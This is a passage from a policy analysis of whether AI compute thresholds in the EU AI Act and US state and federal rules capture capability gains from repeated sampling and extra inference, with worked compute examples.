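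RL consistently helped when the models had one attempt per puzzle. But with 16 attempts, the larger models' coverage (the share of puzzles solved at least once) hardly changed and sometimes fell slightly, and more pre-training often raised it further than spending the same compute on RL. A user who can check 16 answers may gain little from adding reasoning training to repeated sampling. If this also holds for large language models, multiplying a tenfold gain from reasoning training by a separate gain from sampling would count some of the improvement twice. The two gains overlapped only partly, though, because on hard puzzles RL made the models produce correct moves that had been almost absent before.

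### One important task or a mass service

A developer trains a model once, but extra inference takes more compute every time the model is used. A single A100 can generate 10,000 answers to one question from the 70-billion-parameter model in a few hours. A service that generated 10,000 answers to each of 100 million questions a day would need 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP daily, about 44 times the compute used to train the model.

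The formula that Snell and colleagues used to equalise compute budgets shows where the balance lies. Let X be a small model's training compute and Y its total inference compute at normal use. A model with M times as many parameters, trained on the same data and generating the same number of tokens, takes M × (X + Y). If the developer of the small model has the same total to spend, M × (X + Y) − X remains for inference after training. Dividing by Y gives the factor by which the small model can increase its inference. Since X/Y is three times the ratio of training tokens to generated tokens, that factor is

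M + 3 × (training tokens / generated tokens) × (M − 1)

Suppose two models are each trained on 15 trillion tokens, and one has a tenth of the other's parameters. If normal use over a model's lifetime is a billion tokens, the smaller model can use about 405,000 times as many before its total compute for training and inference exceeds the larger model's. If normal use is 150 trillion tokens, the break-even factor is 12.7. The published exchange rates imply that the smaller model would need roughly 14 to 100 times as many tokens to match the larger one, so it would take far less total compute in the first case and more in the second.

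A developer with a mass market thus has little reason to train less and use more inference compute just to stay below a threshold. Epoch AI shows that if one order of magnitude of training compute replaces α orders of magnitude of inference compute, total compute is lowest when training's share is α/(α + 1). With α = 1, that means equal amounts for training and inference. If a developer that planned to use 5 × 10^25 FLOP for each cut training to 5 × 10^24, inference would rise to 5 × 10^26 and the total would be about five times as high. Pistillo and Villalobos likewise doubt that avoiding a threshold this way would make economic sense at scale.

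Ord suggests that someone who needs good performance on only a few tasks could multiply inference by 100,000, and names information for making chemical or biological weapons as a possible target. More models, including stolen ones, could then reach the required level. Someone who downloads an open model or steals a closed one pays only for the inference compute, not for the training. Limited hardware keeps such use small, because raising inference per task 100-fold lets the same chips serve only 1% as many tasks.

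Redwood Research notes that inference can only grow until the AI costs too much to be useful. That limit rises as prices fall. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given capability drops by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, through cheaper hardware, smaller models and shorter chains of reasoning. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. At Epoch AI's rates, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later.

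## What the EU AI Act counts

The AI Act has two tiers of rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform many tasks. Under its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The company that puts such a model on the EU market, called the provider, must document the model, give information about it to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

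The threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to the second tier, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 55, providers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. A model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore subject to the first tier's rules, but its provider does not have to test it for dangerous abilities.

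The guidelines do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so they are the best guide to how it will count compute.

### Computation that counts as training

Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, defines training broadly as whatever a developer does to make the model more capable "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data written by a model). The European Commission derives from this a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The table lists the Commission's main examples.

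| Computation | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other updates to the parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters go into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) | No |
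| Experiments that help only through what the researchers learn | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
| Training a reward model | No |

Neither list includes sampling by users, which is not counted because it is not part of training and happens after deployment.

Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train a model and another 5 × 10^24 to generate answers for reinforcement learning. For a model with about 70 billion parameters, 5 × 10^24 FLOP is enough to generate roughly 18 billion answers of 2,000 tokens each. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold even without the compute used to learn from the answers. If the developer instead releases the model after pre-training and customers generate the same number of answers, the count stays at 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

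There is a technical reason to treat the two cases differently. In the first, the samples change the model's parameters, so everyone who later uses the model benefits, even with a single attempt, whereas in the second only the customers who drew the samples benefit. But the second case may matter just as much for what a determined user can achieve.

Compute used after a model's release can still count, despite the words "prior to deployment". The European Commission treats everything the provider does to develop a model after the start of its main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and tells providers to monitor training compute throughout. If a provider samples answers from a released model and trains it further on the best ones, both the sampling and the training count, provided the data stay private. The guidelines are less clear about answers that a provider first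 generated for customers and later reused as training data. Those answers have become synthetic data, but the provider would have used the compute to generate them anyway.

Compute used for evaluations doesn't count toward the threshold, so a developer can draw 10,000 answers per question in a safety test without bringing the model closer to it. The exclusion for distillation is more awkward, because a small model's total leaves out the compute used to train the larger model it learned from.

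The count is also imprecise. Providers report their compute to two significant figures, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported estimate. A provider could in good faith report 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25.

### Samples that developers throw away

The European Commission requires developers that use best-of-N to create training data to count the compute for the samples they discard as well as those they keep. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten.

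In the Joint Research Centre's study on training compute, by contrast, Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that other models could also use. They compare such data to an ordinary dataset, which a developer can store, share and reuse. It is also hard to tell from a dataset which model generated it. UltraFeedback, for example, contains answers from 17 models, many of them closed, with unknown compute. If the compute for generating data counted, a company that made its own data could face stricter rules than one that bought the same data.

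Discarded samples also make compute harder to estimate. One developer might keep the best of ten generated answers, while another keeps the best of 100. The two could end up with the same training example after using very different amounts of compute, so no standard figure for compute per example is possible.

By the formulas from the first section, a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP to generate a token and 6N to train on one. The table assumes that the model generates its own training data and that all samples are equally long.

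| Samples generated for each one kept | Generation, per token kept | Learning, per token kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2N | 6N | 8N |
| 10 | 20N | 6N | 26N |
| 100 | 200N | 6N | 206N |

If a developer keeps one sample in ten, as in the Commission's example, generating the samples and training on the kept ones takes more than four times as much compute as the training alone. If it keeps one in a hundred, the total is 34 times as high. If the law ignored generation, a developer could use best-of-N on a very large scale, train the model on the winning answers and report only a small fraction of the compute it used.

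Erben and colleagues would not allow this in every case. They count samples that depend on the model's current state, as in AlphaGo Zero's games against itself, because those samples lose much of their value for other models. The answers generated for reinforcement learning in the example above therefore count under both approaches. The two approaches differ on reusable data, where the Commission's position fits the law better because recital 111 expressly names synthetic data generation. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this.

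The Commission's rule excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because a provider may be unable to distinguish such data from other public data. Read literally, the rule would let a developer leave out the compute it used to generate its own synthetic data by publishing that data.

### Why the study leaves out later inference

Erben and colleagues discuss best-of-N sampling, tree search and chains of reasoning, and conclude that using these techniques after release is "outside the purview" of thresholds for developers. They reason that downstream companies would be the ones to adopt them. They accept that a combined measure of training and downstream inference could be useful in some contexts.

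This reasoning fits a customer who downloads a model and writes search software for it. It fits less well when the developer sells the search as part of its own product or sets how long the model reasons before answering, because the developer then knows about the extra compute and controls it. A better argument for the exclusion is that a provider can't know before training how much inference compute each future user will spend on a task, whereas the Act expects the provider to estimate training compute in advance.

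Erben and colleagues treat ensembles similarly. An ensemble sends each question to the most suitable of several models, or collects answers from all of them and filters out the bad ones. The researchers would not add up the models' training compute, because combining models this way typically produces no capabilities beyond those the individual models already have. They argue that if no single model has high-impact capabilities, the ensemble is unlikely to have them either.

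Whether that argument applies to repeated sampling depends on what it means for a model to "have" a capability. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed far more software bugs with 250 attempts per bug than with one. In one sense, it could already fix the additional bugs, but an assessment based on single attempts would have missed most of them.

### How a model below the threshold can be classified

The compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has these capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". A model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP could meet that definition. According to the European Commission, the provider's duties would begin as soon as the model met it.

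Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets a requirement that triggers the presumption, or after they learn that it will. At present, all such requirements are amounts of training compute. The Commission can add benchmarks and other indicators through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation it adopts under powers granted in the main law. Until it does, the provider of a very capable model below the threshold has no clear duty to report the model.

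Article 51(1)(b) gives the Commission a second route, called designation. The Commission can decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data and training compute, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. The Joint Research Centre has also published separate studies on capability benchmarks, safety benchmarks and reach.

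Annex XIII does not mention inference compute, but its criteria do not appear to rule out benchmark results that took thousands of attempts. The Commission could therefore probably designate a model because of what it achieves with repeated sampling. Erben and colleagues rely on designation for small models that turn out to be unusually capable, and would lower the compute threshold only as a last resort.

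Two features of designation limit its use for this purpose. First, the standard is relative. The European Commission does not tie high-impact capabilities to a fixed level, and it expects the required level to rise as the leading models improve. Those models also gain from repeated sampling, so if 10,000 attempts helped every model equally, a small model would be no closer to the leading ones, even though its users could do more harm than before. Second, the rules do not specify whether a comparison should give both models the same number of attempts.

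The other is that the Commission has to act first. When a model crosses the threshold, its provider's extra duties begin immediately. The provider may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence and comply in the meantime, and it cannot cite its safeguards as a reason for exemption. Below the threshold, the Commission has to discover the model's capabilities and justify designating it. The provider's extra duties begin only when it learns of the designation, and it can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

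The Commission has had the power to designate models since 2 August 2025, but there appears to be no reliable public report of it designating a model below the threshold. Article 52(6), in the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, so a designation should eventually become public.

### Companies that add sampling or search

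Many companies build products on models they did not train. The European Commission considers such a company the provider of a modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a third is 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

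A company that draws 10,000 answers from someone else's model and shows its customers only the best one uses no training compute. It leaves the parameters unchanged, so it almost certainly does not become the model's provider. Someone could argue that it does, because repeated sampling significantly changes what the model can do and the one-third figure is only indicative, but the guidelines deal separately with companies that integrate a model into a larger AI system. Such a company may have duties as the system's provider, while the original provider remains responsible for the model.

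The result changes if the company trains the model on the answers it has selected. If the original model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the company adds 5 × 10^24, the company passes the one-third mark and becomes the provider of the modified model. The total training compute, including the original model's, is then 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

When a smaller modification takes a model over the threshold, it is not clear that anyone has to notify the Commission. Suppose a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and another company adds 2 × 10^24 of reasoning training. The total is again 1.1 × 10^25, but the second company isn't a provider on the indicative test, because its modification used only 22% of the original compute, less than the required third. The first company did not carry out the training that took the model over the threshold. The Commission says that few modifications currently reach one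 third and that it may change its approach, but the growth of reasoning training makes cases like this more likely.

Open models below the threshold have the lightest duties. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, publishes its parameters and does not charge for it is exempt from the documentation rules, but not from the rules on copyright and training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Anyone can download an open model and sample from it privately.

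### What providers have to test

Evaluations of models above the threshold can miss capability gains from repeated sampling if evaluators give the model less inference compute than its users will. Article 55 requires evaluations but does not specify how much inference compute they should use. The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* contains more detailed commitments in its safety and security chapter, which applies only to the few providers with duties under Article 55.

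Companies that sign this chapter commit to state-of-the-art elicitation, which can include adjusting the compute a model uses during a test. They also commit to matching the elicitation that realistic attackers could achieve. If an attacker could plausibly make thousands of attempts at a task, an evaluation based on one attempt would fall short of that commitment. But the Code does not specify a number of attempts or tokens.

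That leaves providers much discretion. In the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, a larger token budget alone lengthened the best models' time horizon about sevenfold. Two evaluators who both considered their methods state of the art could therefore report very different abilities for the same model. The European Commission expects outside evaluators to use inconsistent methods at first, and says the AI Office, its department for AI, may work on a common approach.

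Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 binds providers whether or not they sign. If a provider signs, the Commission focuses on checking that the provider keeps its commitments, and may take those commitments into account when setting a fine. Other providers must show that their own measures are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the Code, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

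Providers must also keep assessing risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including after release. This gives them a reason to test again if they add a mode that reasons for much longer or runs many attempts in parallel, because the original evaluation may no longer describe what customers get. These duties apply only to models that the Act classifies as having systemic risk. Providers of other models may sign the safety chapter voluntarily.

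### Whether to raise the threshold

Most of the pressure to change the threshold has been to raise it. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 FLOP because 10^25 captures too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They want the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that regulators can examine each one thoroughly. Their projections for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP.

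Even 10^26 may already be too low for that aim, since Epoch AI projects that about 30 models will exceed it by the start of 2027. Training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year, or tenfold every 17 to 20 months, so raising the threshold once would not be enough for long. Erben and colleagues consider tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute, but worry that developers could not plan around a moving figure. They lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body.

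They also acknowledge that a threshold meant to mark a fixed level of capability would have to fall as training methods improve, because developers need less compute to reach that level. If the threshold is meant to pick out the leading models, however, it has to rise as those models use more compute.

Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would put the 70-billion-parameter model, trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 1.2 orders of magnitude below it instead of 0.2. At the exchange rates in the previous section, the model would need about 25 to 250 times its usual inference compute to match a model at the threshold, instead of about twice as much. But the change would also exempt models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP from the automatic duty to test. Many of these would need very little extra inference to match a model just above the new threshold, and the Commission would have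 to rely more on designation.

According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold for a different reason, to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a way for providers to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

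*AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, raises a more basic objection that a higher threshold would not resolve. It criticises "unidimensional quantitative thresholds" as a departure from the Act's original approach, which defined AI systems by their context and did not depend on a particular technology.

In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). The note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, where the Commission could have introduced measures that account for inference. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one.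 The threshold was apparently still 10^25 FLOP in early December 2026.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which mainly postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment. The provisions on general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk, continued to apply as planned, according to the National Law Review. The Commission can change the training-compute threshold by delegated act, without amending the AI Act itself. Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that it preferred to keep this question separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules.

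Enforcement has changed more than the threshold. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require providers to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information can by itself lead to a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

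These powers could help the Commission find out what users' sampling achieves, although they do not add that sampling to the count. When the Commission evaluates a model, it could use a larger inference budget than the provider did. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It can also send such requests to providers of general-purpose models below 10^25 FLOP, and their answers might give the Commission grounds to consider a designation.

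## What US rules count

No US federal law in force sets a training-compute threshold. California and New York have each set one at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The 10^26 figure comes from a federal order that President Trump revoked before any of these states legislated.

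### Where 10^26 came from

President Biden signed the order in October 2023. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* identifies two complementary definitions of the models the order was meant to cover. The first, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), was based on capability. It covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that "could be easily modified" to do so. The second was based on training compute. Until the Department of Commerce set technical conditions, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

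Companies had to tell the government about planned training runs, who held the model's parameters, and the results of red-team tests. The order did not count inference compute. But the Department of Commerce could update the technical conditions without a vote in Congress, so it could have added a test of what a model achieves in many attempts. It had not done so when the order ended. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

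### What California and New York add up

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to general-purpose models trained on broad data with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Because integer operations count, a developer cannot get below the threshold by training with whole-number arithmetic. According to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

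New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses the same formula, which IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* reproduces almost word for word. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Neither formula counts answers that customers generate with a finished model, because generating them does not train or modify it. Answers generated during reinforcement learning almost certainly count, because generating them is part of the training run. It is less clear whether the formulas count best-of-N samples that a developer generates before fine-tuning a model on them. The EU's guidelines expressly count such samples, including those discarded, but the two state definitions do not mention synthetic data.

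Whether the compute used to generate training data counts can decide whether a model is covered. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, uses it to generate 100 answers to each of many problems, and fine-tunes it on the best answer to each. If the fine-tuning takes 10^24 FLOP, generating the answers takes about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The total is 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP without the generation and 1.14 × 10^26 FLOP with it.

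Before the amendment, New York's act was the only one of these texts that covered some models below 10^26. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original definition covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and models distilled from them at a compute cost above $5 million. By Heim and Koessler's 2024 price estimates, training with 5 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $35 million, so a distilled model trained with that much compute would have been well above the $5 million threshold. Distilled models are strong candidates for the gap that critics describe, because they can be very capable for their training compute. The amended definition follows California's and has no distillation clause.

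### Which companies have the heavier duties

Both states impose most of their duties on "large frontier developers". In California, these are companies that have trained a frontier model and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish a less demanding transparency report, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

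New York originally measured a company's size by its spending on compute. The thresholds were $5 million for any one frontier model and $100 million for all of a company's models together, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced them with a revenue test, and AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* puts the new threshold at $500 million a year.

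Revenue is easy to measure but gives little information about a model. A company with billions of dollars from investors and no sales can train a model with 10^27 FLOP and remain in the lighter tier. A company with large sales and a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP has no duties under either definition, however capable the model is.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier, which could fall below the threshold, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that further legislation may then be needed. The act also directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department can recommend a lower threshold or a capability test, but only the legislature can adopt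 either.

New York has assigned its act to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the office's tasks are to administer the act, enforce some of its provisions and approve federal rules as an alternative standard for reporting incidents. None of these tasks involves changing the 10^26 threshold.

### Whether developers must test with realistic budgets

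Neither California nor New York specifies how much inference compute developers must use when testing a model. California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk, but the developer chooses the tests and can allow one attempt per task or 10,000. New York's act also requires the developer to publish a framework that explains its approach to risk thresholds.

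A promise in a framework does have legal force, though. If a developer promises to test models with at least the token budget its customers can buy, and then tests with less, it breaks California's law and risks a fine of up to $1 million. A developer whose framework doesn't mention token budgets avoids this risk, so cautious lawyers have a reason to leave budgets out.

The definition of catastrophic risk is a second argument for larger sampling budgets. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives it as a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Attackers who make thousands of attempts are foreseeable, so an assessment based on one attempt arguably leaves out part of the risk. But a developer could reply that the law requires it to follow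 its own framework and does not prescribe a method.

California requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. Adding a mode that runs 100 attempts in parallel to a model already on the market leaves its parameters unchanged but may change what customers can do with it. The developer must explain in its own framework when it considers a modification substantial, so it largely decides whether the new mode needs a report.

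A company that builds a sampling or search system on another firm's model has no duties as a frontier developer in either state, because it has not trained a frontier model. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, written before the amendment, noted that the RAISE Act does not regulate deployers or ordinary users as a separate class.

The law is less clear if that company also trains the model further. Suppose it adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning to a model that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The total, 1.1 × 10^26, passes the 10^26 threshold because the count includes the original run. But California's definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use, and this company used only a fifth of the required amount.

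The original developer may still be responsible for harm that involves someone else's software. SB 53 excludes harm from a model combined with other software from its definition of catastrophic risk only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. In a best-of-N system, the model writes every candidate answer and the software only chooses among them, so the model's contribution would be hard to deny.

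### The federal order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, bases current federal policy on a capability test. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, federal agencies must develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency then determines whether a model has reached that level, as the law firm Pillsbury explains.

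Developers of covered models can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) states that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or permits for developing or releasing AI models.

A capability test could cover a model trained with little compute, but the result depends on the inference budget that the testers allow. Larger token budgets improved results so much in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests that the same model could fall below the federal line at one budget and well above it at another. Because the process is classified, outsiders cannot check which budget the government uses. The test also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model whose answers about biological weapons improved with repeated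 sampling would not become a covered model for that reason.

Practice may be stricter than the order's text. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, describes the administration's current approach as in effect a licensing regime. It also reports that the White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

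### What would trigger the bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act has two versions. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the first, which is still in committee according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Its main trigger is training compute. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model by the same threshold as the states, 10^26 operations, and like them counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started training such a model.

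Money then determines how heavy the duties are, measured over the previous 36 months:

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

Large developers would have to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor. Very large ones would also need an assessment by a licensed verification organisation. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, applied even its lowest tier only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* criticised this because a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could have trained frontier models without any duties.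 Under the July bill, any developer that passes the compute threshold would have the basic transparency and incident-reporting duties, whatever its revenue.

The spending test lists development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, but not running models for customers. A company that spent $8 billion on development and $20 billion on running models for customers would probably fall short of the $10 billion needed for the top tier.

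For models above the threshold, the July bill comes closer than the state laws to covering gains from inference. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and gives "adding a new feature" as one example. A mode that runs many attempts and returns the best could qualify. The bill would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write criteria for such modifications, and the criteria could include a large increase in the inference budget.

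The same phrase appears in the definition of a frontier model, which counts the computing used for any substantial modification toward the training total. The argument that this includes inference compute is weak, because the definition concerns computing used to train a model, and adding a sampling mode takes almost no training compute.

Under the bill, the Under Secretary could raise the threshold of 10^26 FLOP but not lower it. The Under Secretary must aim for a level that covers models that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. But such advances are usually a reason to lower a threshold. If repeated sampling made models trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP dangerous, the Under Secretary could not use this power to cover them, and Congress would have to change the law.

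Verification organisations could respond faster. Each would have to propose its own benchmarks and methods and explain how it would keep them up to date. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an organisation's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. An organisation that still tested with one attempt when attackers routinely made thousands might therefore lose its licence. However, only very large developers would need its assessment.

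Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues compare the powers that these three bills would create:

- The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards.
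- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use.

All three would let the government block dangerous models. A ban would depend on a regulator's decision, but that does not settle which models the regulator may examine. Hashim and colleagues give no compute, capability or spending trigger for any of the three. The SAFE AI Act's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), refers to "frontier models" without defining them. Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the target as the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. Either phrase could mean a compute threshold, a capability test or both.

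The SAFE AI Act offers the most direct way to test models with a realistic number of attempts, because government evaluators could choose that number. The draft would also let a Commerce Department body require limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". If officials measured growth with a fixed number of attempts, they could miss gains from additional attempts. Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months.

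### Two test cases

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and sells a mode that makes 100 attempts at each question and returns the one that a verifier scores highest. The model's training compute is half the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP, or 0.3 orders of magnitude below it. On tasks where the exchange rates given earlier hold, the model would need only two to four times its usual inference compute to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

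In the second case, the company publishes the same model's parameters, and a user makes the 100 attempts on their own hardware. If the developer trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the model has about 645 billion parameters. Generating 100 answers of 2,000 tokens each then takes 2.6 × 10^17 FLOP, or about 14 minutes at the peak speed of one A100. The user would need several A100s to hold the model, but nobody else would notice the extra computation.

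| Text | Company sells the model with 100 attempts | User makes 100 attempts with the open model |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Below the reporting line | Below the reporting line |
| SB 53 | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model |
| RAISE Act, as first signed | Covered only if distilled from a frontier model | Developer covered only if it distilled the model from a frontier model |
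| RAISE Act, as amended | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model |
| Executive Order 14409 | Could qualify on cyber capability, but participation is voluntary | Could qualify before release, but the user has no role |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act, SAFE AI Act | Depends on the definition of a covered model | Depends on the definition of a covered model |

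The company's size does not change the result under the two state laws. Even if another model above 10^26 makes it a large frontier developer, its framework has to cover only its frontier models, so it could sell the smaller model with 100 attempts and publish no assessment of it. In the EU, the same model would exceed the 10^25 threshold, and its provider would have to evaluate it.

If the company in the first case used the samples for training, slightly more than another 5 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning would bring the total above 10^26. The model would then be a frontier model under both state laws and the July bill.

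In the second case, lowering the threshold, the obvious remedy, would affect only the developer. A large frontier developer that released the parameters of a model trained on 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have to follow its framework and publish a summary of its risk assessment at release. A user who later made 100 or 100,000 attempts with the model would have no duties under either state law. The developer's tests before release would therefore be the main chance to find out what such a user could do, and neither state requires those tests to include more than one attempt.

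## Whether a threshold must track these gains to do its job

No law in force counts the samples that users draw, but this is a fault only if a threshold has to count them to do its job. The argument that thresholds fail therefore depends on what that job is. In full, it runs:

1. A training-compute threshold exists to pick out models with dangerous capabilities.
2. Repeated sampling and longer reasoning raise some models below the threshold to that level of capability.
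3. No other rule brings those models under the stricter duties.
4. The threshold therefore misses what it exists to find.

Critics differ in how strongly they state the conclusion. Toby Ord wrote in the Forethought version of his essay that rapid growth in inference after release would "derail" governance by training-compute thresholds, but changed this to "potentially undermine" in the revised version. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats the claim that best-of-N sampling can greatly change a model's risks without extra training compute, but cites earlier papers for it and offers no new measurements.

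### What the threshold is for

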